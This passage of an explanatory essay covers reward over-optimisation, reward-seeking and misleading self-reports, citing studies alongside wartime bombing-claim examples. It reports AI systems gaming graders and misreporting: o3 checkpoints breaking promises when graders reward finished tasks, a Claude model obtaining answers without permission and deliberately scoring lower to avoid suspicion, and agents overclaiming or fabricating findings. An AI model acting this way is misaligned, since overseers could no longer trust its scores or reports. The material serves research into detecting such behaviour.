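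A target can also distort the work even when the count is accurate. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. A Vietnamese naval officer recalled that the patrols then concentrated on waters crowded with fishing boats, where they could search many quickly, rather than where they were more likely to find the enemy.

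## Training a model on grades it can influence

A language model in training can come to produce inflated results without knowing that anyone wants them, unlike the gunship crews in Laos, who knew that their commanders wanted high counts. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and each update makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. If the grader overrates an attempt by mistake, the update reinforces it just as it would good work. Over many updates, the model can produce more and more of whatever the grader overrates, even if the grader had no bias at the start.

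### Choosing the highest score

A simpler version of this happens without training, whenever someone picks the highest-scoring of several attempts. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, and the grader's score for each is the answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the grader overrates answers as often as it underrates them.

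Quality and error are independent, so their variances add, giving the scores a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the highest of the 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of the winning score on average, about 1.25. A developer who treated that score as the answer's quality would think the answer twice as far above average as it is. Choosing by score still helps, because an answer picked at random has an average quality of 0, but the answer chosen by a perfect grader would have an average quality of 1.77.

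*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when quality and error are both normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, only a fifth of the winning score would reflect quality. The winner would score about 3.9 but have a quality of 0.8, so a noisier grader gives a higher score to a worse answer.

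Statisticians face the same problem when they compare many models and report the winner's score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) notes that one standard remedy is to choose a model on one set of data and evaluate it on another. In the example, another grader whose errors were independent of the first grader's would, on average, score the winning answer at its true quality of 1.25.

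With errors like these, the chosen answer keeps getting better as the number of attempts grows, though more slowly than its score. Rare but very large errors can reverse that. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is worthless, with a quality of −3, but contains something that leads the grader to give it a 10:

| Attempts | Average winning score, ordinary errors only | True quality of the winner, ordinary errors only | True quality when one answer in 1,000 fools the grader |
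|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

A worthless answer of this kind wins whenever it appears. The chance that it appears is less than 2% with 16 attempts and 63% with 1,000. A developer who tested the grader on a few hundred typical answers might never see the error that later makes a worthless answer win. Raising a grader's score so far that real quality stops rising or starts to fall is called *over-optimisation*.

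### Reward models and how far to trust them

People can't rate every attempt in a long training run, so developers often use a reward model, usually one trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and a common formula converts the difference into a predicted preference:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

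A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The developer can then use the reward model's scores in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, as in the example above. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write high-scoring answers more often.

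Gao and his colleagues measured what happens to real quality in both cases. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

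Two formulas described the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

- R is the average gold score, set to 0 for the original model.
- d measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. Take an answer that the optimised model has written, divide its probability under that model by its probability under the original, and take the logarithm. The average over many answers is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, and d is its square root.
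- α sets how fast quality improves with distance before the second term takes over.
- β sets how strongly the gain shrinks as the distance grows.

The values of α and β depend on the reward model and the method. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain has vanished at about 2.7 times that distance. Past that point the developer has a model that is worse than the original but has a much higher proxy score. (The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.)

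For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance is the square root of this, so it grows very slowly with the number of attempts, from about 1.4 for 16 attempts to 2.4 for 1,000. The researchers chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves a model away from its starting point much faster because each step builds on the last, but Gao and colleagues warn that an equal distance doesn't mean an equal amount of optimisation in the two methods.

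More preference data and larger reward models improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy noticeably more than one with 1.2 billion, but both are tiny by current standards. The gold scores, which stood in for the truth in these experiments, also came from a model.

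The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on preferences directly. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for real quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted the results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use their results to work out how much data would make a given amount of training safe.

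Developers now train models against graders far more heavily than they did in 2022. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes repeated rounds in which a reward model or a model judge scores new answers, as well as reinforcement learning for agents across about a million environments. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than the initial training on text.

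Many of those environments use automatic tests, which also contain errors that a model can exploit. In an earlier study reproduced in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents improve programs over many rounds while watching an easily computed measure of performance. The measure improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms. The agents' running record of progress would have shown each of these attempts as a success.

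A developer can add a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects cheating. But the monitor then becomes part of the grader, and training favours whatever cheating it misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that works well early in training may fail to detect cheating later. The false-pass rate, F, can therefore rise during training even though the monitor hasn't changed, so a value of F measured beforehand may no longer apply.

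When the monitor detects cheating, their alternative confines the resulting changes to a separate set of parameters instead of penalising the cheating. The developer deletes these parameters at the end of training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent cheating that the monitors had missed.

### When the model supplies its own reward

A reward model at least starts from other people's preferences. In some methods the model that produces the work also grades it, which saves the cost of human ratings. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) described one such loop:

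1. The model writes several answers to each instruction.
2. The same model, with a prompt that asks it to act as a judge, scores the answers.
3. The developer turns the scores into pairs of better and worse answers.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the better ones, and the process begins again with the improved model.

Over successive rounds, the models became better at following instructions and at judging answers, so each round started with a better grader. The researchers expected the improvement to level off in practice. The loop can only work if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Any preference the model has for its own familiar style also affects the reward.

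*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies an even simpler reward: the logarithm of the probability the model gives an answer. This is closely related to perplexity, the measure of unexpectedness that Wataoka and colleagues used to explain self-preference. Among answers of the same length, the least surprising one gets the highest reward. Training on this reward makes the model more confident in what it already considers plausible. That can help with reasoning problems, and the paper cites work in which this reward outperformed trained reward models on them, but it does not measure whether an answer is true.

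The grader and the writer can also influence each other without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used one language model, with two different prompts, to both write and grade essays. The model scored an essay and gave feedback, then revised the essay in response and scored it again. People rated the essays by the same criteria, and the paper defined reward hacking in this setting as a significant gap between the model's scores and the human ones. An agent that keeps revising its work until it approves of the result is doing something similar, and its final approval is weak evidence of how much the revisions helped.

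In a small experiment reported in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) gave a model almost complete control of its grades. After each answer, Qwen3.5-2B chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. Before training began, Zhong asked the model to grade its answers to test questions. It gave a single number in 71 of its 248 replies, and 42 of those were 9s, the highest grade.

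The training directly rewarded only a valid rating, not a high one. But it also compared 16 answers to the same prompt and reinforced those that had received higher ratings, so an answer could be reinforced for inducing a generous rating. In one of the 60 runs, the model ended up writing "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". Other runs produced word salad or expressions of universal love. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the varied outcomes make it hard to predict what a model will learn from such a reward.

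### Training on agreement among a model's own answers

In mathematics, a model can produce its own reward in a way that is harder to influence with flattering words. It solves the same problem many times, and the most common final answer counts as correct. This often works because different mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this as the reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step the model attempted 16 problems 32 times each. An attempt earned 1 if its final answer matched the most common one for that problem, and 0 otherwise. They also trained a version that was rewarded for matching the correct answers, and tested both on competition problems that neither had trained on.

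At its best, training on agreement roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each of the three problem collections the researchers used. With two of them, it practically matched the peak result of training with the real answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the final result with real answers.

A model can improve this way without learning any new mathematics. Suppose its individual attempts are right 45% of the time, but the right answer is the most common one for 60% of problems. If training made every attempt agree with the most common answer, overall accuracy would rise to 60%. But on the other 40%, the model would lose any correct attempts it used to make. According to a proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer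 is right.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped at about the same time. The model had learned an easier way to make its attempts agree, by writing a string of nearly random text and ending with the same final answer almost regardless of the problem. When all attempts agree, they all pass, so T and F are both 100%. The pass rate is then at its highest, but the grader's verdict carries no information about whether an answer is correct.

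*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports another version of this collapse in a smaller Qwen model. On a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about the top speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's other attempts at those problems had also ended in 0. The model could still reason correctly, but after training its final answers no longer depended on that reasoning.

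Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Stopping at the right moment preserved most of the gain. To find that moment, they needed real answers for only 1% of the DAPO problems.
- Taking the most common answers from the original model, and never updating them, made training much more stable and worked about as well. The model could no longer change the standard by changing its own answers.
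- Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and accuracy came close to that of training with real answers on the whole set. The researchers could identify easy problems without an answer key, by how often the original model agreed with itself.

The researchers also trained the model on a test's unlabelled questions just before it took the test. Its performance improved modestly and did not collapse, even on a set of only 30 problems. They suspect that the model quickly settled on an answer to each problem, after which every attempt earned the same reward and training had nothing left to reinforce. With a steady supply of new problems, giving them all the same answer seems to become easier than settling on an answer to each.

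Later methods have tried to make the benefits last longer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply in three Qwen models under ordinary majority voting but stayed stable under its own method, which also uses rephrased versions of the questions. Researchers still disagree about when training without answers works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites studies in which models improved even with spurious rewards, or because test problems had leaked into their training data. Some of the gain from majority voting may have little to do with the votes. Shafayat and colleagues' results also come from a single model.

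### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

All of these failures can occur even when a model has no information that a grader exists. But a capable model may also work out how its developers score it and aim for a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards helpful work, a model aiming for a high score behaves the same way as one aiming to help the user.

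The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what the grader and users liked, not how any model had behaved. If the copies' style followed the grader in both cases, their beliefs about the grader must have influenced them more than their beliefs about users.

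This contrast was necessary because a simpler test, in which the documents gave only the grader's preference, had failed. A model could assume that users wanted the same thing and follow the preference for their sake. The researchers then tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or a company's leadership. In most tests it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please, but it often missed the model trained to please users.

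Across 14 programming tests, the later o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents put two of those other parties in conflict with each other, the results changed much less between checkpoints, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about.

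In a second experiment, on honesty, an agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. Before the test, the researchers taught some copies of the early and late checkpoints that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They taught other copies that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks.

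| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred finished tasks. In one transcript, the model recalled that leadership considered any broken commitment a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

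Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on programming tests, and these provided a further check. On one choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the ordinary version.

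The main finding still rests on one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and checkpoints that never went through safety training. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Højmark and colleagues warned that a negative result in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. They had needed many adjustments to get their own documents to work reliably.

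Recent models show other signs of the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card in which a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An overseer who trusted the score would have underestimated the cheating and accepted the result.

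### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Working out what the grader checks is useful in almost every environment, whereas a shortcut such as editing a particular test file is useless in most of them. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 attempts, divided equally among the environments. A shortcut that works in only one environment can be reinforced in up to 1,000 attempts if there are ten environments, but in at most ten if there are 1,000. A strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced in any of the 10,000 attempts, however many environments there are.

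*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model. The less likely a language model is to think about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be for reward-seeking to become dominant. In this setup, enough variety can always make up for a low starting probability over the range considered. The boundary between cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is close to a straight line when variety and starting probability are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

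Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, addresses the question more generally. It presents a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during training, and tests it on several training set-ups. The paper argues that such measurements give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

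Developers often respond to a shortcut by adding training environments where it fails. If more varied training does favour reward-seeking in the largest models, this remedy would remove the shortcut but could strengthen the general habit of looking for what the grader rewards. Variety also favours useful general skills, such as arithmetic and careful reading, because they help in many environments. How fast reward-seeking grows relative to these skills depends on how common each is at the start and how much each raises the score, and a toy model can't supply those numbers for a real training run.

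### From high scores to misleading reports

Suppose a grader reads an agent's report on 100 files but not the record of its work. One agent reads all 100 files and says so. A second reads 80 and admits it, and a third reads 80 but claims to have read all 100. If the grader gives more credit for a complete review, the first and third agents score the same, and the second scores lower. Training on such grades would favour the false claim over the admission, and would give an agent no reason to read the last 20 files. Smyth and colleagues suspected that this explained the overclaiming they measured.

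The closest early evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators that their answers were right even when they were wrong. The researchers also trained comparison models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, the models' explanations became unconvincing because nothing rewarded them, and this left many evaluators unsure. The models' persuasiveness changed with the reward, which is good evidence that the reward caused it.

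*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, October 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to agents' reports about their own work. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first scored each investigation on its own, either by how concerning its findings were or by a pass-or-fail judgment on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to narrate conclusions it had not established. Such an auditor's reports look like successful investigations because the training rewarded that appearance.

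The researchers got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which was harder to exploit, and by including models with nothing to find, which was necessary to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The auditor still learned from a model's verdicts, so training against a judge doesn't inevitably lead to inflated findings.

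There is experimental evidence that some rewards teach models to persuade people of wrong answers or to present unsupported conclusions, but weaker evidence that such training caused widely used agents to overclaim. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists downplaying problems among the things current models do to score well, but that is an interpretation of their behaviour. Smyth and colleagues tested finished models, whose false claims might also come from losing track of a long task or from imitating the confident summaries people write. To separate these causes, a developer could train two copies of one model on the same long tasks, show the grader only the final report from one copy and the full record from the other, and then count each copy's overclaims.

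## Evidence from outside the actor's account

An assessor who reads only the actor's report can question it, discount it or apply stricter rules to it, as the American bomber command did after the Lille raid, but none of this supplies facts that the actor never had. The assessor can instead check the result independently, for example with a photograph of the ground under a bomber or a query to the database that an AI agent was supposed to change. Gathering such evidence usually takes more resources than rereading the report, so it matters how much more error it corrects.

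### The Butt Report

In the first two years of the Second World War, Britain's Bomber Command learned what its night raids had achieved mainly from its crews, who bombed what they took to be the target in the dark and reported this when they returned. In January 1941 the Air Staff planned a campaign against German oil plants, assuming that half the bombers would find the target and that their average aiming error would be no more than 300 yards.

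There were already reasons to doubt this. Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, had estimated in October 1940 that only a fifth to a third of the aircraft he sent out found their primary target. In December, photographs of two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen showed no major damage to either, although 296 aircraft had supposedly attacked them.

By the summer of 1941, more bombers carried cameras. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, to compare the bombers' photographs with the crews' claims. Butt examined 633 photographs from just over 500 sorties (flights by single aircraft) in June and July. If a photograph showed identifiable ground, he could compare the aircraft's real position with the one its crew had recorded. He counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of the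 target.

His report of 18 August 1941 gave these results for aircraft that Bomber Command had recorded as attacking their targets:

| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles | Recorded attacks for each aircraft within five miles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 | 3 |
| Over French ports | 2 in 3 | 1.5 |
| Over Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| Over the Ruhr, an industrial region | 1 in 10 | 10 |
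| At full moon | 2 in 5 | 2.5 |
| At new moon | 1 in 15 | 15 |

The standard was generous. A circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles, and that radius is almost 30 times the aiming error the oil plan had assumed. Many of the aircraft Butt counted as successful would have bombed open country.

The crews operated the cameras, so the photographs were not wholly independent of them. But a crew that mistook one town for another would still have photographed the town it was actually over. Closer questioning could not have corrected the error, because the crew believed its own account.

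The variation also showed which claims to trust. As with the torpedo claims, inflation was worst where success was rare. A reported attack on a French port had probably come within five miles of the target, but one on the Ruhr probably had not.

### One in three or one in five

Later accounts of the report give different main figures because they count different groups of aircraft. According to the report, as quoted in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, of the aircraft recorded as attacking, "only one in three got within five miles." The historian Richard Overy, in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 55* (2013), gives one in five of all the bombers sent out.

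Both figures are right. One third of the bombers recorded as attacking came within five miles, but about a third of the bombers sent out were not recorded as attacking. Of every nine bombers sent out, about six were recorded as attacking and two came within five miles, or about 22% of those sent out.

War History Online wrongly combines the two figures when it says that one in five of the bombers that reported success came within five miles. Overy's summary also changes denominators, because his figure of one in ten for the Ruhr applies only to aircraft recorded as attacking. Another figure in circulation, 5% of all bombers sent out, does not follow from Butt's numbers.

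### The RAF's objections

Peirse found the results hard to believe, arguing that such poor accuracy could not have produced the damage Bomber Command was known to have done. But the command had little solid information about that damage. Sir John Slessor, a senior RAF officer, later described the evidence from Germany as "travellers' tales", according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society.

Other officers criticised the method:

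- Air Vice-Marshal Carr, who commanded one of the bomber groups, said that an aircraft might have hit its target without bringing back a photograph of it. Butt acknowledged that nearly half of the photographs had not been taken at the moment of bombing. He kept them because they still showed whether the navigator knew where the aircraft was.
- Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, Bomber Command's senior staff officer, said that the weather in June and July had been unusually bad. The command's new research unit then surveyed the three months from July and found that only 15% of bombs fell within five miles of the target. It counted bombs, not aircraft, so the comparison with Butt's figures is inexact, but the results had clearly not improved.
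- Saundby also objected that the photographs covered only a tenth of the sorties. The number was less of a problem than he suggested. If 500 sorties had been a random sample, the margin of error around one in three would have been about four percentage points. Aircraft on the same raid shared the same weather, so the real margin was somewhat wider.
- The sample was not random, however, and Saundby suspected that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Arthur Harris, who later led Bomber Command, thought they gave them to their best crews. If Harris was right, the true results were even worse than Butt's figures.

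Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, thought the figures might be "wide of the mark" but accepted that the problem was serious. Even a large error in the method would not have made the assumptions behind the oil plan correct. Portal called improving night bombing perhaps the greatest operational problem facing the RAF. Attention shifted from aiming bombs to navigation, because a few hundred yards of aiming error hardly mattered if an aircraft was more than five miles from its target.

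Overy argues that historians have exaggerated the report's influence on the RAF's decision to attack whole cities. A directive of 9 July 1941, more than a month before the report, had assigned most of the bombing effort to working-class and industrial areas.

Photographs corrected the count, but crews still made mistakes. After a raid on Mannheim in May 1942, many crews were "most definite" that they had reached the town, and some described recognising its features and the river. Night photographs and other evidence indicated that they had wasted almost the whole raid on forest fires and possibly decoys. A history published by the Government of Canada quotes Harris's furious letter about it. An interviewer who judged these crews by their confidence or the detail in their accounts would have believed them.

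### A stronger judge without access to the result

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, directly compared a better reader with better evidence. They asked an AI agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. After each change, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would do so. The number depended on whether the page had a clear sign-up button or link, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. The agent did not know this formula.

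An assessor then decided whether to keep the change or undo it. The researchers tried three assessors, with three runs of six changes for each:

- The first relied on the agent's own claim that the change was an improvement.
- The second was a stronger model. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default, and to beware of attractive additions that made the page larger.
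- The third used the simulator's count and kept a change only if sign-ups rose.

The agent reported all 54 of its changes as improvements, but 56% brought no gain. The table shows the true-pass rate (T), the false-pass rate (F) and the average number of sign-ups, which started at about 33.

| Assessor | T | F | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
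| Stronger model reading the record | 63% | 40% | 100 | 87 |
| Simulator's count | 100% | 0% | 113 | 113 |

In one run that relied on the agent's claims, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added three common features for attracting sign-ups: a line about the site's popularity, an email box and a customer's testimonial. Sign-ups fell to 91, but the agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

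The stronger model was a much better assessor than the agent. Its percentages correspond to accepting 5 of 8 real improvements and 4 of 10 harmful changes. It reported nine successes when there were eight, an inflation ratio of about 1.1, compared with 2.25 for the agent's claims. But its total was close only because the three improvements it rejected nearly offset the four changes it accepted that had made the website worse.

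Its reasons were sensible. It accepted a new heading section and a list of benefits as a clean, helpful change, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become larger. It rejected two useful rewrites because it suspected, from indirect evidence, that they had broken some links. It could work out the size of the page from the files, but not how much size mattered to the simulated visitors.

The researchers then gave the agent a task whose success anyone could see in the finished page, which had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same model now made no errors. In an earlier version of the experiment, 17% of the changes it accepted on this task had achieved nothing, but that problem disappeared once the researchers stopped cutting off part of its input. Relying on the agent's claims still failed, because half of the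 changes accepted that way brought no gain.

### How far the experiment goes

Park and Choi describe their work as a pilot, with one agent model, one stronger model as judge, and only 18 changes per assessor on the main task. The simulator's perfect score is true by definition, because the study used the same count to decide which changes to keep and which were real improvements. The informative results are that the stronger model made errors on the first task and none on the second.

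A sceptic could also object that the researchers wrote a formula that penalised plausible changes, then showed a model could not guess it. The researchers reply that real websites behave similarly, citing experiments in which about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help or did harm. Those experiments support the direction of the result, but a different formula would have changed its size.

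The agent did better with the simulator, and the decisions about which changes to keep seem to have mattered more than the sign-up counts it received as feedback. When the agent learned only whether each change had been kept, the final average was 110 instead of 113. Three runs are too few, however, to rule out a modest effect from the counts.

The simulator's count was also an imperfect measure of value. In one case the agent removed the email confirmation step. Sign-ups rose, so the change counted as an improvement. The stronger model rejected it because it would bring in unverified users. This was scored as one of the model's three mistaken rejections, but many website owners would consider it the better decision.

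Real measurements also contain noise, which this simulator avoided by using the same imaginary visitors before and after each change. If 10% of a real site's visitors sign up and a change raises the true rate to 10.7%, a test with 1,000 people per version will show no improvement about 30% of the time. A harmful change of the same size will look like an improvement about as often. T would then be roughly 70% and F roughly 30%, not much better than the stronger model's 63% and 40%. Reducing the error to around 5% would take about 10,000 visitors per version, so an outside measure needs enough data as well as independence.

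### Tests that the agent cannot see or edit

Software developers can get outside evidence by running tests that they hide from the AI agent. Suppose a developer asks for a program that calculates postage, and the agent can see tests for parcels of one, two and five kilograms. A program that only stores those three answers will pass the visible tests but fail a hidden test with a three-kilogram parcel. The hidden test can also catch honest mistakes, such as the agent misunderstanding how the price changes between the weights it was shown.

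*SpecBench* measured how much better agents did on visible tests than on hidden ones. According to Park and Choi's summary, the gap grew steeply with task length. A high score on the visible tests is therefore least reliable for long tasks, which people are also less likely to check themselves.

Hiding the tests is not enough if the agent can change them or the program that calculates the score. *RewardHackingAgents*, another benchmark that Park and Choi describe, covers agents that alter the calculation or let test data leak into a model's training. A developer can prevent many of these problems by keeping the tests on a separate machine, copying the finished work there and ignoring any score the agent reports.

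Park and Choi separated the agent from the simulator by putting them in separate containers, on networks with no connection between them. The simulator could read the website's files, but the agent could not reach the simulator or its stored results. To check this, the researchers placed a secret string on the simulator's network. Before each run, they confirmed that their controlling program could fetch the string and that the agent could not. After each change, they searched the agent's output for the string, which never appeared; they would have stopped the experiment if it had.

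A hidden test can still gradually lose its value if an agent receives a score after every attempt, because the agent can learn which changes raise the score without ever seeing the test. Park and Choi warn that an agent might eventually work out their simulator's formula this way. Telling the agent only "accepted" or "rejected" reveals less, and a developer can keep some tests unused until the work is finished. Without such precautions, the agent may over-optimise for the hidden tests, just as it can for a reward model.

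### Checking the final state

For tasks such as issuing a refund, the direct evidence is the state of the system after the agent has finished. Suppose a customer is owed $686. An assessor can:

1. record the account before the agent starts;
2. let the agent finish, and disregard its closing message;
3. query the payments database with access that the agent does not control;
4. check that there is exactly one refund, for the right amount and to the right customer;
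5. compare the other records to see whether the agent changed anything it should have left alone.

In Advani's study, a program graded the customer-service runs by checking the final database, so a confident closing message, which misled the model judges, could not affect the program's grades.

Such a check works only if someone can specify the right final state. If the query looks for a refund but not for duplicates, an agent that has issued the refund twice will pass. The check may also miss harm done along the way, such as sending the customer's details to the wrong person, if the database doesn't record it.

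Outside evidence does not always add much. Park and Choi report that *EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues, 2025) found a model judge very effective at detecting cheating on programming tasks, and that hidden tests added little. They attribute this to the cheating being plain to see in the record. Likewise, a transcript can show whether an agent opened a file, so an assessor may need only a capable model with that transcript. A claim that customers like a new design is different, because the evidence is in the customers' behaviour.

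### The missing tanks in Kosovo

Even evidence collected independently of the actor can be incomplete. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its army out of Kosovo, and afterwards sent a team to examine the sites where pilots had reported hitting military vehicles. The team's findings started a dispute that the available evidence still can't fully settle.

Nardulli, Perry and colleagues (2002), in *Disjointed War*, a study for the US Army, compare the main counts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) adds the Serbian figures:

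| Source | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | about 120* | about 220 | about 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93* | 153 | 389 |
| Wrecks, as published by Newsweek in 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian claims | 13 | 6 | 27 |

\* Includes self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air.

The contrast between 93 and 14 exaggerates the disagreement. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the 93 included damaged vehicles as well as destroyed ones, and both tanks and self-propelled guns. The ground team had found 12 wrecked self-propelled guns as well as the 14 tanks. The comparable number of wrecks was therefore 26, which leaves 67 reported hits without a wreck. (The minister gave the number of wrecked personnel carriers as 12, not 18.)

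NATO had started with 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent gave this breakdown:

| NATO's finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck found | 26 |
| No wreck, but support from several sources | 67 |
| Could not confirm | 60 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |

If all 93 accepted hits were real and there were no others, the pilots' inflation ratio was about 1.9. If only vehicles left as wrecks count as successes, the ratio was about 7. Which ratio to use depends on the purpose, not only on the evidence, because a damaged tank may be a success for one purpose and a failure for another.

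### The case for removed wrecks

NATO's explanation was that the Yugoslav army had taken away most of the vehicles it could repair or use for parts. Armies commonly do this, and pilots had reported that vehicles they hit one day were gone the next. The ground team did not arrive until July. By then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the strikes were four weeks to three months old. The team's deputy leader said its job was to examine the equipment that remained, not to count successful strikes.

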